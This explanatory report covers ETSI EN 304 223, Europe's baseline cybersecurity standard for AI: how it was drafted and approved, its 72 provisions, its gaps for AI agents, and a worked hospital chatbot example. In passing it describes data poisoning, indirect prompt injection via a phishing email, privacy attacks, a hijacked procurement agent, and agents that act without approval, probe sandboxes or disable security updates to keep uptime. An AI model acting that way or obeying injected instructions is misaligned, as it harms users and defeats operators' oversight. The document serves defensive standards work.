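# ETSI EN 304 223: the European standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI

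## What is EN 304 223, and how did it become a European Norm?

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is a European standard for protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems against attackers. It is 16 pages long and free to download. Most importantly, it sets out 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles, which follow an AI system from design through development, deployment and maintenance to disposal. The threats it addresses include data poisoning, where an attacker plants malicious material in the data a model learns from, and indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in content the model later processes. The standard covers generative AI and other systems built on deep neural networks, but not systems that academics build only for research and never deploy.

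In EN 304 223, a provision with "shall" is a requirement, and one with "should" is a recommendation. The standard is voluntary, so the document itself does not oblige anyone to follow either kind. Its authority depends on who wrote it and who approved it, and both changed between 2023 and 2025.

### ETSI and its two kinds of document

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a not-for-profit association with its headquarters at Sophia Antipolis in the south of France. It is one of three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, along with CEN and CENELEC. It has over 900 member organisations from more than 60 countries, including companies, research institutions and governments (ETSI, 2026). Members do most of the drafting in technical committees. EN 304 223 comes from the Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI), which Scott Cadzow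 chairs.

TC SAI issued the text twice, first as a Technical Specification (TS) and then as a European Norm (EN, which ETSI also calls a European Standard). Both can contain "shall" requirements, but they are approved differently. As ETSI's *Standards making process* explains, a TS needs only the consent of the committee that drafted it, after which ETSI's secretariat tidies and publishes the text. An EN has to win a vote of national standards organisations, the bodies that governments recognise for this work in each country. Once approved, an EN, unlike a TS, obliges those organisations to give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

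### From UK guidance to an ETSI specification

The text of EN 304 223 originated in the UK. In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cybersecurity, published guidelines for secure AI system development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then worked with the NCSC on a document closer in form to a standard. From 15 May to 9 August 2024 the department held a "call for views" on its plan to write a voluntary code of practice for the UK and then take it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard.

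The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the plan, 80% agreed with it, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Support for each of the twelve draft principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures are poor evidence of opinion in the countries that would later vote on the EN, because of the 72 organisations that disclosed where they had their headquarters, 54% were in the UK and only 7% (about five) were elsewhere in Europe.

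Some opponents thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make security requirements compulsory at once. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, reported that some of its members liked the two-part plan, but that most contributors to its response saw no need for a new national code. It wanted the government to encourage the use of existing standards for AI systems and then look for gaps. This objection matters when interpreting the 80%, because many submissions came from trade bodies with numerous members, and the percentages appear to count each submission once. They therefore measure the share of submissions, not the share of firms.

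The government cited the scale of support and went ahead. It said it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast. The specification did appear quickly, within three months of the code. The government answered techUK's proposal to start from existing standards only indirectly, by listing relevant standards and publications under each principle of the code. It told those who wanted mandatory requirements that it would concentrate on the global standard for now.

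The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code included a thirteenth principle, on what to do with data and models at the end of their life, because some respondents had asked for one and the government wanted to match international definitions of the AI lifecycle that can include retirement. The government replaced the term "data controllers", which has a fixed meaning in data protection law, with "data custodians". It rejected proposals on ethics, bias and safety as outside the scope of a code on security. It also published an implementation guide with the code and promised to update both to mirror whatever ETSI produced.

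TC SAI quickly produced TS 104 223, the original version of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It is dated April 2025, and ETSI (2025) announced it on the 23rd of that month. The committee kept the 13 principles, and the provisions under the first eight are almost word for word those of the British code. Much of the editing removed references to Britain. For example, "UK consumers" became "consumers", and a pointer to the UK data protection regulator's guidance became a general reminder about data protection. The committee also added a sentence to the definitions of developers and system operators, relating each to roles in the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In both the TS and the EN, the definition of end-users still includes the British code's reference to "the voluntary Code", without explaining which code that is.

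### The approval procedure

ETSI made the specification an EN through its EN Approval Procedure (ENAP), which combines a public consultation and a vote. ETSI uses ENAP for standards that its own members propose. It has a separate procedure for harmonised standards, which support a particular EU law at the European Commission's request. The September 2026 edition of ETSI's Directives sets out the ENAP rules (ETSI, 2026). The vote on EN 304 223 took place under an earlier edition, but ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023), written for the national organisations, already describes the same sequence.

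A European Norm (EN) starts with a proposal from at least four ETSI members. The technical committee adopts the work, drafts the text and approves it. During this time, the rules provide for a "standstill", in which national organisations and ETSI members undertake not to begin national standards work that could prejudice the coming EN.

The secretariat then makes the draft available to the national organisations, which have 90 days to consult people in their own countries, send in comments and vote. For EN 304 223, this period ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025 and covered draft V2.0.0. Slovenia closed its national enquiry on 30 November, which left its standards institute about a week to settle a position. Certain European stakeholder organisations named in EU law may comment but not vote. Companies also have no vote at this stage, even if they were active in the committee, and must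 work through their national organisation.

Each country has one vote, weighted according to a table in ETSI's rules. A country can vote only if either a member from its government or the national organisation itself contributes to ETSI's budget. A draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes cast are in favour. Abstentions and missing votes do not count as votes cast. Countries with at least half of the total weight must also take part, and an explicit abstention counts as taking part. If countries with 60% of the total weight vote yes or no and all the others abstain, the draft needs support from countries with only 42.6% of the total weight (71% of 60%).

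Only the votes of countries in the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose members are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, decide whether ETSI adopts a draft as an EN. If the draft passes, the adoption covers all EU and EFTA countries, including any that voted against it, and any other countries that voted in favour. The UK belongs to neither group. Under these rules, although the UK government wrote most of the text, a British vote could not count towards making it a European Norm and could determine only whether the adoption extended to the UK.

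After the vote, ETSI separates technical comments, which propose to add, remove or modify a provision, from all others. If the vote succeeds and there are no technical comments, the secretariat finalises and publishes the document. If there are technical comments, the committee meets to discuss them and classes the resulting changes as minor or substantial. Even minor changes lead to a second vote, for which ETSI allows 60 days in its list of procedural milestones.

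EN 304 223 cannot have gone through a second vote, because ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, the day the first vote closed, and the document's history table lists only one round. According to ETSI, a draft can go straight to publication only if it receives no technical comments, so it seems that no national organisation proposed a change to any provision, or at least none that ETSI classed as technical. *A world first* (2026), an article in ETSI's magazine, describes the consultation as "rigorous" and says it reached the national standards bodies of over 30 European countries. The lack of technical comments may mean that those bodies were content with the text, or that few people in most of those countries had looked at it closely. A breakdown of votes and abstentions would help to show which, but neither the standard nor ETSI's announcements contain one.

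### Publication and the national deadlines

ETSI published the EN in December 2025 as version V2.1.1 and announced it on 14 January 2026. The foreword sets three deadlines for the national organisations, two of which fall on the same day:

- By 31 March 2026 they had to announce the EN at national level.
- By 30 September 2026 they had to publish it as a national standard or endorse it. Publication means an identical text, in translation if they wish, with no restrictions on its application. Endorsement means a notice that the EN has been approved, with its number, title and date and the place to obtain it. Either way the EN gains the status of a national standard.
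- Also by 30 September 2026 they had to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

Estonia and Slovenia had both adopted the standard nationally before ETSI issued its press release. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists EVS-EN 304 223 as valid from 31 December 2025. The Slovenian Institute for Standardization published its version, SIST EN 304 223, on 6 January 2026, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a page in iTeh Standards' online catalogue.

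These deadlines bind only standards organisations. A company that had not followed EN 304 223 by 30 September 2026 acquired no new legal duty on 1 October. The Estonian entry for the standard lists "None" under connected directives or regulations. ETSI's magazine article of May 2026 mentions no revision of the text.

### What changed between the specification and the norm

The 72 provisions are the same in both documents, in number, order and wording. Even an apparent slip survived. Under principle 5, one provision refers the reader to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, and another refers to clause 5.2.2 for open source. Clause 5.2.3 is about the supply chain and clause 5.2.2 about infrastructure, so the two references look as if someone had swapped them. The differences lie around the provisions:

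| Part of the document | TS 104 223 (April 2025) | EN 304 223 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | 72 | The same 72 |
| Normative references | 21 | None |
| Informative references | 3 | 25: the earlier 3, the 21 former normative ones, and TS 104 216 |
| Title of clause 4 | "Audience" | "Stakeholders", with the same five groups |
| Outline of the five lifecycle phases | In the scope clause | In the introduction |
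| Guidance on assessing conformity | No pointer | Pointer to TS 104 216 |
| National deadlines | None | In the foreword |

Only the change to the references could affect what an organisation has to do. In ETSI's documents a normative reference is "necessary for the application" of the text, whereas an informative one may be useful but is not required for conformance. The specification's 21 normative references included the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, but also a superseded draft from the US standards agency NIST, corporate frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon, and a beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Read literally, the specification made all of these necessary, which the EN no longer does. TC SAI probably did not intend that requirement, because the provisions never cite the documents, which appear only in a line of references under the heading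 of each principle.

The legal notice at the front also differs slightly. In the specification, ETSI disclaimed any assurance that the document was technically accurate or conformed to any law. The EN lacks that sentence, perhaps only because ETSI changed its standard wording, but it still excludes liability for damages.

The draft sent to the national organisations in September 2025 already had the changes to the references, the clause title and the pointer, so TC SAI must have made them before the vote began. The vote turned one committee's specification into a text that national bodies across the EU and EFTA must adopt and may not contradict with standards of their own. An organisation that already met every provision of TS 104 223 also met those of the EN.

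### The claim to be first

ETSI has claimed to be first with both versions. In April 2025 Cadzow called the specification "a global first in setting a clear baseline for securing AI". In May 2026 ETSI's magazine called the EN "the first global standard" to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI lifecycle for everyone in the supply chain. The two versions have identical provisions, so if any document was first with them, it was the specification, which came eight months before the EN.

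Little of the content was new, either. The NCSC's guidelines had covered secure AI development in 2023, and the British code had nearly all the same wording in January 2025. The government recommended the code as a set of requirements drawn from existing international frameworks and standards. ETSI's claim to be first is plausible if it means that ETSI was the first recognised standards organisation to issue baseline requirements specifically for AI security, covering every phase from design to disposal. The NCSC's text was guidance, the code was a government publication, and ISO/IEC 27001 comes from standards bodies but covers information security in general.

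The word "global" should be read with the same care, as should the description of EN 304 223 as the first "globally applicable" European Standard. Anyone can download the text and apply it, and hardly anything in it depends on being in Europe, but the same is true of any free technical document in English. As an EN, it has formal effect in the 27 EU countries, the four EFTA countries, and any other participating country whose standards organisation voted for it. ETSI writes that it welcomes adoption worldwide, but no standards body in the United States, India or Japan is obliged to adopt it.

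## Whom does the standard cover, and what does it require?

EN 304 223 applies to any AI model or system that someone intends to deploy. ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. The scope includes deep neural networks and generative AI but is not limited to them, so a bank's fraud classifier is subject to the same 72 provisions as a chatbot. The standard applies regardless of the organisation's size or the system's risk, and the only exemption is for academic research. Open-source models are in scope, although EN 304 223 describes some provisions for developers as "less applicable" to them.

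### The five stakeholder groups

Developers create or adapt an AI model or system, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is a Developer. System Operators deploy a system within their infrastructure or maintain it, including as contractors for clients. Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data a system depends on, or set the policies for its use. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and "affected entities" are people and technologies outside it. An organisation can belong to several groups. For example, a company that builds a model and runs it in-house is both a Developer and a System Operator.

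The UK government's code included a table of common cases. Under that table, an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is probably a System Operator, and a vendor that sells models without developing or deploying them is probably out of scope. ETSI left the table out, so a reseller has to work out from the definitions alone whether the standard covers it.

Nearly all the duties fall on Developers and System Operators. Most principles name the groups to which they "primarily" apply, but these lists are unreliable for Data Custodians. They are listed under Principle 7, whose provisions never mention them, but not under Principle 2, which requires them alone to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data (5.1.2-5). End-users have a single duty, because 5.2.1-4 includes them among those who "shall" protect sensitive data. An employer can enforce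 that duty through its staff policies, but it is hard to see how a consumer who has never heard of the standard could conform to it.

The definition of affected entities appears to contain a mistake. It describes them as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, wording that ETSI took unchanged from the British code. Read literally, this excludes a loan applicant whom a bank's model rejects and includes people whom the model does not affect. According to the next sentence, these individuals do not necessarily interact with the system, so the drafters probably meant people who are affected by a system without using it, which would include the applicant. The mistake has little practical effect because affected entities appear in only one provision, 5.3.1-3, which recommends that Developers and System Operators support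 them during and after a security incident.

### The attacks in view

Data poisoning and prompt injection are two of the attacks that help explain what the provisions are for. An attacker could poison training data by editing web pages that a developer is going to scrape, so that the resulting spam filter lets through any message containing a certain phrase. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national agencies, gives an example of prompt injection in which a hidden prompt in a phishing email causes an email-monitoring assistant to download malware.

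The other two are attacks on privacy. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, for example by querying a face recognition system until they can roughly reconstruct someone's face. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, knowing that someone's record was included is alone enough to reveal their diagnosis.

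ETSI defines data poisoning and model inversion but not the other two. The British code's glossary defined "inference attack", but ETSI dropped that entry.

### From design to disposal

The first four principles concern secure design and contain 26 of the 72 provisions. Principle 1 requires organisations to include AI security in staff training and to tailor it to people's roles. Under principle 2, when Developers and System Operators decide whether to create a system, they must document the problem it would solve and the security risks it would bring. They must design it to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failure (5.1.2-2). They must also limit its permissions on other systems to what its function requires (least privilege) and assess the risk of those permissions (5.1.2-6). For example, an assistant that only looks up customers' orders should be able to read the order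 database but not change it.

Principle 3 is about threat modelling, in which a team works out in advance how someone might attack a system. Developers and System Operators must analyse threats and manage risks (5.1.3-1), and must do so again when they add or update a setting (5.1.3-1.1). Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded functions, such as image input in a model used only for text (5.1.3-1.2). If Developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell System Operators, who must tell End-users (5.1.3-2). Principle 4 is about human responsibility and consists mostly of recommendations.

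Principles 5 to 9 cover secure development and contain another 31 provisions. Principle 5 starts with an inventory of assets, since an organisation cannot protect a dataset or model it has lost track of. Where model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) could be confidential, Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place (5.2.1-4.2), though the provision does not name specific safeguards. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the Developer's controls. Principle 6 is more concrete and requires Developers to create separate environments for development and model tuning, enforce the separation with technical controls, and keep non-public training data inside the training and development environments (5.2.2-3). A Developer that lets outsiders use a model through a programming interface must add controls against attacks through it, such as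 a limit on the rate of requests (5.2.2-2).

Principle 7 covers the supply chain. A System Operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify the choice in writing. Developers and System Operators must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3), so they cannot rely on the publisher's results alone. This could be one of the more expensive requirements for a small firm, although the standard does not specify which evaluations to run.

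Under principle 8, Developers must release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share (5.2.4-1.2). A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The recipient can recompute the hash to check that the component is the one the Developer released, but a match does not rule out poisoned training data. Developers must also document where they obtained public training data and how they used it (5.2.4-2), because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Principle 9 requires a security assessment of everything a Developer releases (5.2.5-1) and further testing by the System Operator before deployment (5.2.5-2).

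Only 15 provisions cover the stages after development. Principle 10, on deployment, requires System Operators to tell End-users how the system will use and store their data, and to explain its limitations and likely failures. During maintenance, Developers must provide security updates "where possible" (principle 11), and System Operators must log system and user actions (5.4.2-1, under principle 12). At the end of a system's life, principle 13 requires System Operators to involve Data Custodians and securely delete data and configuration details (5.5.1-2). It also requires secure disposal when an organisation transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data (5.5.1-1). Disposal makes sense after a transfer, because the seller should not keep copies, but it makes little sense when ownership is shared and both parties presumably still want the asset.

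### How much of it is binding on those who adopt it

Sorting the provisions by the first "shall" or "should" in each gives 49 requirements and 23 recommendations.

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Threat evaluation and risk management | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
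| Development | 5. Assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with End-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | 2 | 0 |
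| All | | 49 | 23 |

Four of the 49 requirements also contain a recommendation (5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1). The most important is 5.1.3-1, which requires anyone who wants to conform to analyse threats, but only recommends that the analysis cover data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

Almost half of the recommendations fall under principles 4, 9 and 12. The one "shall" in principle 4 requires Developers and System Operators to build and maintain technical measures to support human oversight where it "is a risk control" (5.1.4-3). This requirement does not apply to an organisation that does not count oversight among its controls. Principle 9 requires testing but not independent testers (5.2.5-2.1), so a Developer can conform by having its own staff test the model. Under principle 12, System Operators must keep logs but are only advised to analyse them (5.4.2-2),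 so an operator could conform even if nobody looked at the logs until something had gone wrong.

Major updates raise a similar problem. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again (5.4.1-2). They must test everything they release (5.2.5-1), which may include updates, but a Developer could argue from the weaker wording of 5.4.1-2 that it does not.

One argument for this leniency is that independent testing of every system would be a heavy burden on a shop with a chatbot. The NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides, gives international alignment on "minimum security requirements" as one aim, and attributes the AI industry's support to requirements that are reasonable and proportionate. The case for leniency is weaker with log analysis, which is a small burden for a small system and one of the likelier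 ways for an operator to notice an attack.

### Indirect prompt injection and risk tolerance

The standard's introduction lists data poisoning, model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection as risks that distinguish AI from traditional software. Five provisions mention poisoning, but no provision mentions model obfuscation or indirect prompt injection, and the standard doesn't define "model obfuscation". Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* therefore overstates what the standard covers by saying it contains measures "designed for these AI-specific risks", at least for indirect prompt injection.

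Some of the general provisions apply to indirect prompt injection. The standard defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model through specially crafted inputs, which fits an email containing malicious instructions well, and 5.1.2-2 requires systems to withstand such attacks. Least privilege limits the damage if they do not. Other related provisions do not fit this kind of attack. The checks on data and inputs in 5.2.1-4.1 apply "when designing the model" and again when someone revises it, whereas an injected instruction arrives while the system is running. Under 5.2.5-4.1, Developers should make sure that outputs do not give System Operators or End-users unintended influence over the system, but the person who writes the malicious email is usually neither. Read carefully, the standard requires some defence against indirect prompt injection, but a reader could go through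 all 72 provisions without thinking of it.

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 also weakens the requirements. System Operators "shall" apply controls to the risks they have identified, but based on considerations that include cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Two operators could run the same system, find the same risk, and both conform even if only one fixed it. Weighing cost against risk is normal in information security, and a standard for every kind of AI system could hardly prescribe one level of protection for all of them. But the risk tolerance is the operator's own, and other people may bear the losses. If an attacker uses a company's assistant to steal its customers' data, the customers bear much of the loss, and the provision does not require the company to give their losses any weight.

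### Is the baseline enough for AI agents?

The standard never mentions AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions towards a goal, usually by operating other software, without a person approving each step. Its closest term is "autonomous systems", which appears only as an example of an affected entity. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which TC SAI published seven months before the EN, does define "agentic systems", "prompt injection" and "excessive agency" (a system's ability to act beyond its intended scope). But the guide is not binding, and none of its four main scenarios (a chatbot, a fraud detector, a commercial language model and an open-access one) is primarily about an agent.

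The NCSC considers agentic systems covered despite the omission. In a blog post of May 2026, which the British business site New Business republished, it described EN 304 223 as setting out baseline requirements for AI systems "writ large, including agentic systems". The standard's definitions support this reading, since an agent generates decisions for human-defined objectives.

There are also good reasons for leaving agents unnamed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU legislators made the same choice in the AI Act, which defines AI systems by what they do so that the definition need not change whenever the architecture does. The same reasoning applies to a European Norm, which ETSI cannot amend without another national vote. Many of the ways agents fail are also familiar. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call AI systems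 "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to secure them within existing cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline.

One scenario shows what the standard's general provisions would and would not prevent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every change appears under the agent's trusted identity. An organisation that followed EN 304 223 would have avoided the original error, since 5.1.2-6 rules out access the agent did not need, and 5.1.2-4 would have required a risk assessment of the tool if it came from outside. But an agent that approves payments needs permission to do so. Once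 an attacker controls it, the logs that 5.4.2-1 requires would record the fraud as ordinary business, and no provision requires a fresh check of authorisation before each payment.

The same guidance also supports the view that the baseline is too thin. It lists EN 304 223 as a resource, yet warns of "the immaturity of relevant standards" and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, which concluded that the technical standards then being developed for the AI Act "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". That conclusion was not about EN 304 223, but the drafters of the AI Act standards at least had the chance to take agents into account.

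Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that by August 2026 the NCSC had issued its own interim advice after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved or intended. The NCSC told organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. For higher-risk deployments it recommended a robust sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach, but warned that agents might find weaknesses in the sandbox too. The table compares some of the controls in this advice and in the joint guidance with the closest provisions of the standard.

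| Control recommended for agents in 2026 | Closest provision in EN 304 223 | What the provision lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct identity for each agent | 5.2.2-1: evaluate access control frameworks ("shall") | Any mention of identities for AI systems |
| Short-lived credentials | 5.1.2-6: only the permissions a function requires ("shall") | A time limit |
| A sandbox for the running agent | 5.2.2-3: separate environments ("shall") | Application beyond development and tuning |
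| Human approval before high-impact actions | 5.1.4-1: capabilities for human oversight ("should") | A requirement, or any action that needs approval |
| Real-time monitoring | 5.4.2-2: analyse logs ("should") | A requirement, or any time frame |
| A means of halting the agent at once | 5.2.2-5: an incident management plan ("shall") | Any mention of stopping the system |

The standard mainly addresses threats from attackers, but the incidents behind the August advice show that an agent can do harm without one. Better wording on attacks would not fix this. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots. The closest provisions in EN 304 223 recommend, but do not require, monitoring for unexpected behaviour.

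The NCSC's two positions are consistent if the standard is a minimum to which organisations add further controls. Compliance is a weaker basis for trusting a supplier, because a company could plausibly meet all 49 requirements while running an agent with permanent credentials, outside any sandbox and with no quick way to stop it, if its own risk assessment had accepted those risks. A customer buying an agent would need to ask separately about credentials, sandboxing and how quickly the agent can be stopped.

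## How can an organisation apply the standard and show that it conforms?

EN 304 223 sets requirements, but ETSI leaves guidance on meeting them and checking conformity to companion documents. ETSI published an implementation guide, TR 104 128, in May 2025 and a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, in January 2026. The specification for assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, a British site that carries public-sector announcements.

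### The companion documents

ETSI's guide is 74 pages long, more than four times the length of the standard. For each provision it gives the full text, the threat behind it, and example controls for four scenarios. ETSI wrote the guide for the earlier specification, but the provisions have not changed since, so the examples also apply to the European Norm. The guide's forerunner appears to be Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned from a security architect at the technology company Kainos. The two guides open with the same sentence, and ETSI's still refers readers to the British data protection regulator on many pages. Organisations outside the UK would have to use their own regulator's advice instead.

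ETSI notes that solutions other than the guide's can also meet the provisions, but the guide affects how one reads the standard. ETSI writes that organisations follow the recommendations "unless they are not appropriate", for example because of the type of model an organisation uses. On that reading, a company needs a reason to skip a recommendation, which the standard marks with "should". In the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously or weekly where the risk is high to once a year where it is low. ETSI also makes allowances for an organisation's size. In one example, a small team building an open-access model has no formal risk management framework and describes its risk assessments on a wiki page.

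The guide's scope excludes how to verify conformity with each provision, which TS 104 216 is meant to cover. ETSI's magazine article of May 2026 describes the guide and several other supporting documents but does not mention TS 104 216, which suggests that ETSI had not published it by then. As of January 2026, therefore, ETSI had not settled what an assessor should check, what counts as evidence or who may assess. An organisation can assess itself or hire an outside firm, but either way someone has to devise the criteria.

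The third document is less closely tied to the standard than ETSI's announcement suggested. On 14 January 2026 ETSI described TR 104 159 as a "domain-specific application" of the 13 principles to generative AI, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. The published report, ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), is organised by type of harm instead of by principle. It surveys laws in jurisdictions including Brazil and Utah, then covers copyright, misinformation, deepfakes, spam and malicious code, with ways to detect, report and remove harmful content. Much of this concerns how people use AI, whereas EN 304 223 covers attacks on AI systems. As a Technical Report, it also cannot add requirements. Its most useful clauses for someone applying the standard are those on direct and indirect prompt injection, since no provision in EN 304 223 names either.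 ETSI adds that the same threats and mitigations are relevant to AI agents.

### A hospital chatbot

One case in ETSI's guide is a hospital that builds a chatbot to give general health advice and schedule appointments. The chatbot uses another company's language model through a programming interface. The guide groups the hospital with a large enterprise, a small shop and a local council and gives the same example controls for all four, so the hospital has to work out what those controls mean for patients.

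Under the standard's definitions, the hospital is a Developer because it builds the chatbot and a System Operator because it runs it. Whoever controls access to the hospital's patient data is the Data Custodian. The company that created the model is also a Developer. Patients and booking staff who use the chatbot are End-users, and a patient who never uses it but loses an appointment slot because of its mistake is presumably an affected entity.

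The hospital must first carry out due diligence on the model company (5.1.2-7). ETSI suggests asking the company for evidence that it follows the specification, and the hospital would keep the reply on file. If the company has no such evidence, the hospital could review the company's published documentation and record the findings, as ETSI suggests for a small organisation.

Provision 5.2.1-1 requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them. For a chatbot, ETSI's list includes each version, the datasets, the software libraries, the programming interfaces and any components for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The hospital's inventory might list its standing instructions to the model, the patient leaflets that the chatbot looks up, and the link to the booking system, each with a version number and an owner.

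The next step is the threat model (5.1.3-1). ETSI advises mapping how data flows through the chatbot and recording the likelihood, severity and mitigation of each threat. The threat model should cover ordinary cyberattacks, attacks on language models, and functions that the hospital does not use, such as image input. One entry could be a user who types instructions meant to make the chatbot reveal another patient's appointments.

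The natural control for that threat is to limit the chatbot's permissions (5.1.2-6) so that it can reach only the logged-in patient's bookings. ETSI suggests checking such limits by listing every integration with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with those permissions. The list and the specialist's written answer would both be evidence.

The hospital must then test the chatbot, as a Developer before release (5.2.5-1) and as a System Operator before deployment (5.2.5-2). One round of tests could probably meet both requirements. ETSI recommends using the "Top 10" list of language-model application risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and concentrating on the risks in the threat model. It also suggests checking the accuracy of the answers and the chatbot's performance under load. A useful test report would list each attack,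 whether it worked, what the hospital changed and the result of repeating the attack.

Once the chatbot is running, the hospital must keep logs (5.4.2-1). ETSI suggests recording timestamps, session identifiers and response times. It advises against storing the full text of prompts and answers unless the hospital anonymises it or needs it for troubleshooting. In the guide's example, the organisation encrypts the log, restricts access and keeps it for a year.

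When the hospital retires the chatbot, it must involve the Data Custodian and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" (5.5.1-2). ETSI's example covers conversation logs, prompts and configurations, along with any data the hospital sent to the model company for fine-tuning. The disposal record would list each item, with the date and method of deletion and the Data Custodian's signature. The hospital would probably have to rely on the model company's assurance that it had deleted anything on its own servers.

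Some provisions produce no evidence because they do not apply. ETSI marks the requirement to release cryptographic hashes as not applicable to the chatbot, presumably because the hospital has no model to release. A careful hospital would record such exclusions and the reasons for them, since an assessor could otherwise mistake them for gaps.

### Where two assessors could disagree

These records would show that the hospital did the work, but not that it did it well enough. If its testers tried 200 prompt injections and three revealed another patient's appointment, the hospital would still have met 5.2.5-1, which requires the system to be tested but sets no pass mark. Whether it had met 5.1.2-2, which requires the system to be designed to withstand attacks, would depend on the assessor's judgement. One assessor might accept the result because the hospital fixed all three failures, and another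 might conclude that there are more to find.

The other records leave similar room for disagreement:

| Hospital's evidence | Why one assessor might accept it | Why another might not |
|---|---|---|
| A threat model that it reviews once a year | ETSI allows annual reviews for lower-risk systems | Wrong health advice can injure someone, so the risk is high and reviews should be far more frequent |
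| A button that lets staff cancel the chatbot's bookings | ETSI's own example for appointments is an override of this kind | ETSI's example assumes low to moderate impact, and a mistake over an urgent scan could be serious |
| A log without the text of conversations | It exposes less health information if someone steals it | It cannot show what an attacker typed or what advice a patient received, although the purpose of the log includes investigating incidents |
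| The model company's letter confirming deletion | The hospital cannot inspect the company's servers | Nobody independent has checked |

The wording of the provisions adds to the problem because the standard has no scale for terms such as "appropriate" (5.1.2-5) and "proportionate" (5.2.1-4.2). The severity of a threat also depends on context. In ETSI's examples, indirect prompt injection is a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low risk for a tool that summarises internal documents. The risk for a hospital chatbot could be closer to either, depending on what the chatbot can read and do.

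The guide's examples do not always help. Provision 5.4.2-4 recommends watching for changes in a system's behaviour over time, and the example for the hospital's chatbot is "No action taken", because users' prompts do not train the model. But the hospital does not control the model, and if the company behind it makes a change, the chatbot may behave differently. Elsewhere ETSI suggests automated tests when a chatbot moves to a new major version of its model, but a smaller change might not trigger them. I think an assessor should not accept the hospital's inaction here, even though the guide's example would allow it.

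On 27 January 2026, ETSI launched TS 104 008, a method for automated, ongoing conformity assessment of systems that change after an audit. ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer sufficient. The method covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. To use it for EN 304 223, an assessor would still need to decide what each of the 72 provisions requires.

When the UK government asked in its 2024 consultation whether the draft code was detailed enough, 45% of respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. The government replied that it did not want a prescriptive code. A good reason to avoid one is that new attacks could soon make a fixed threshold obsolete, but without fixed thresholds, claims of conformity are hard to compare. A hospital choosing between two model companies that both claim to follow the standard cannot tell from the claims alone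 whether they applied it equally strictly. TS 104 216 could make such claims easier to compare without altering any provision, for instance by setting out the minimum evidence for each one.

### Who uses it, and does it work?

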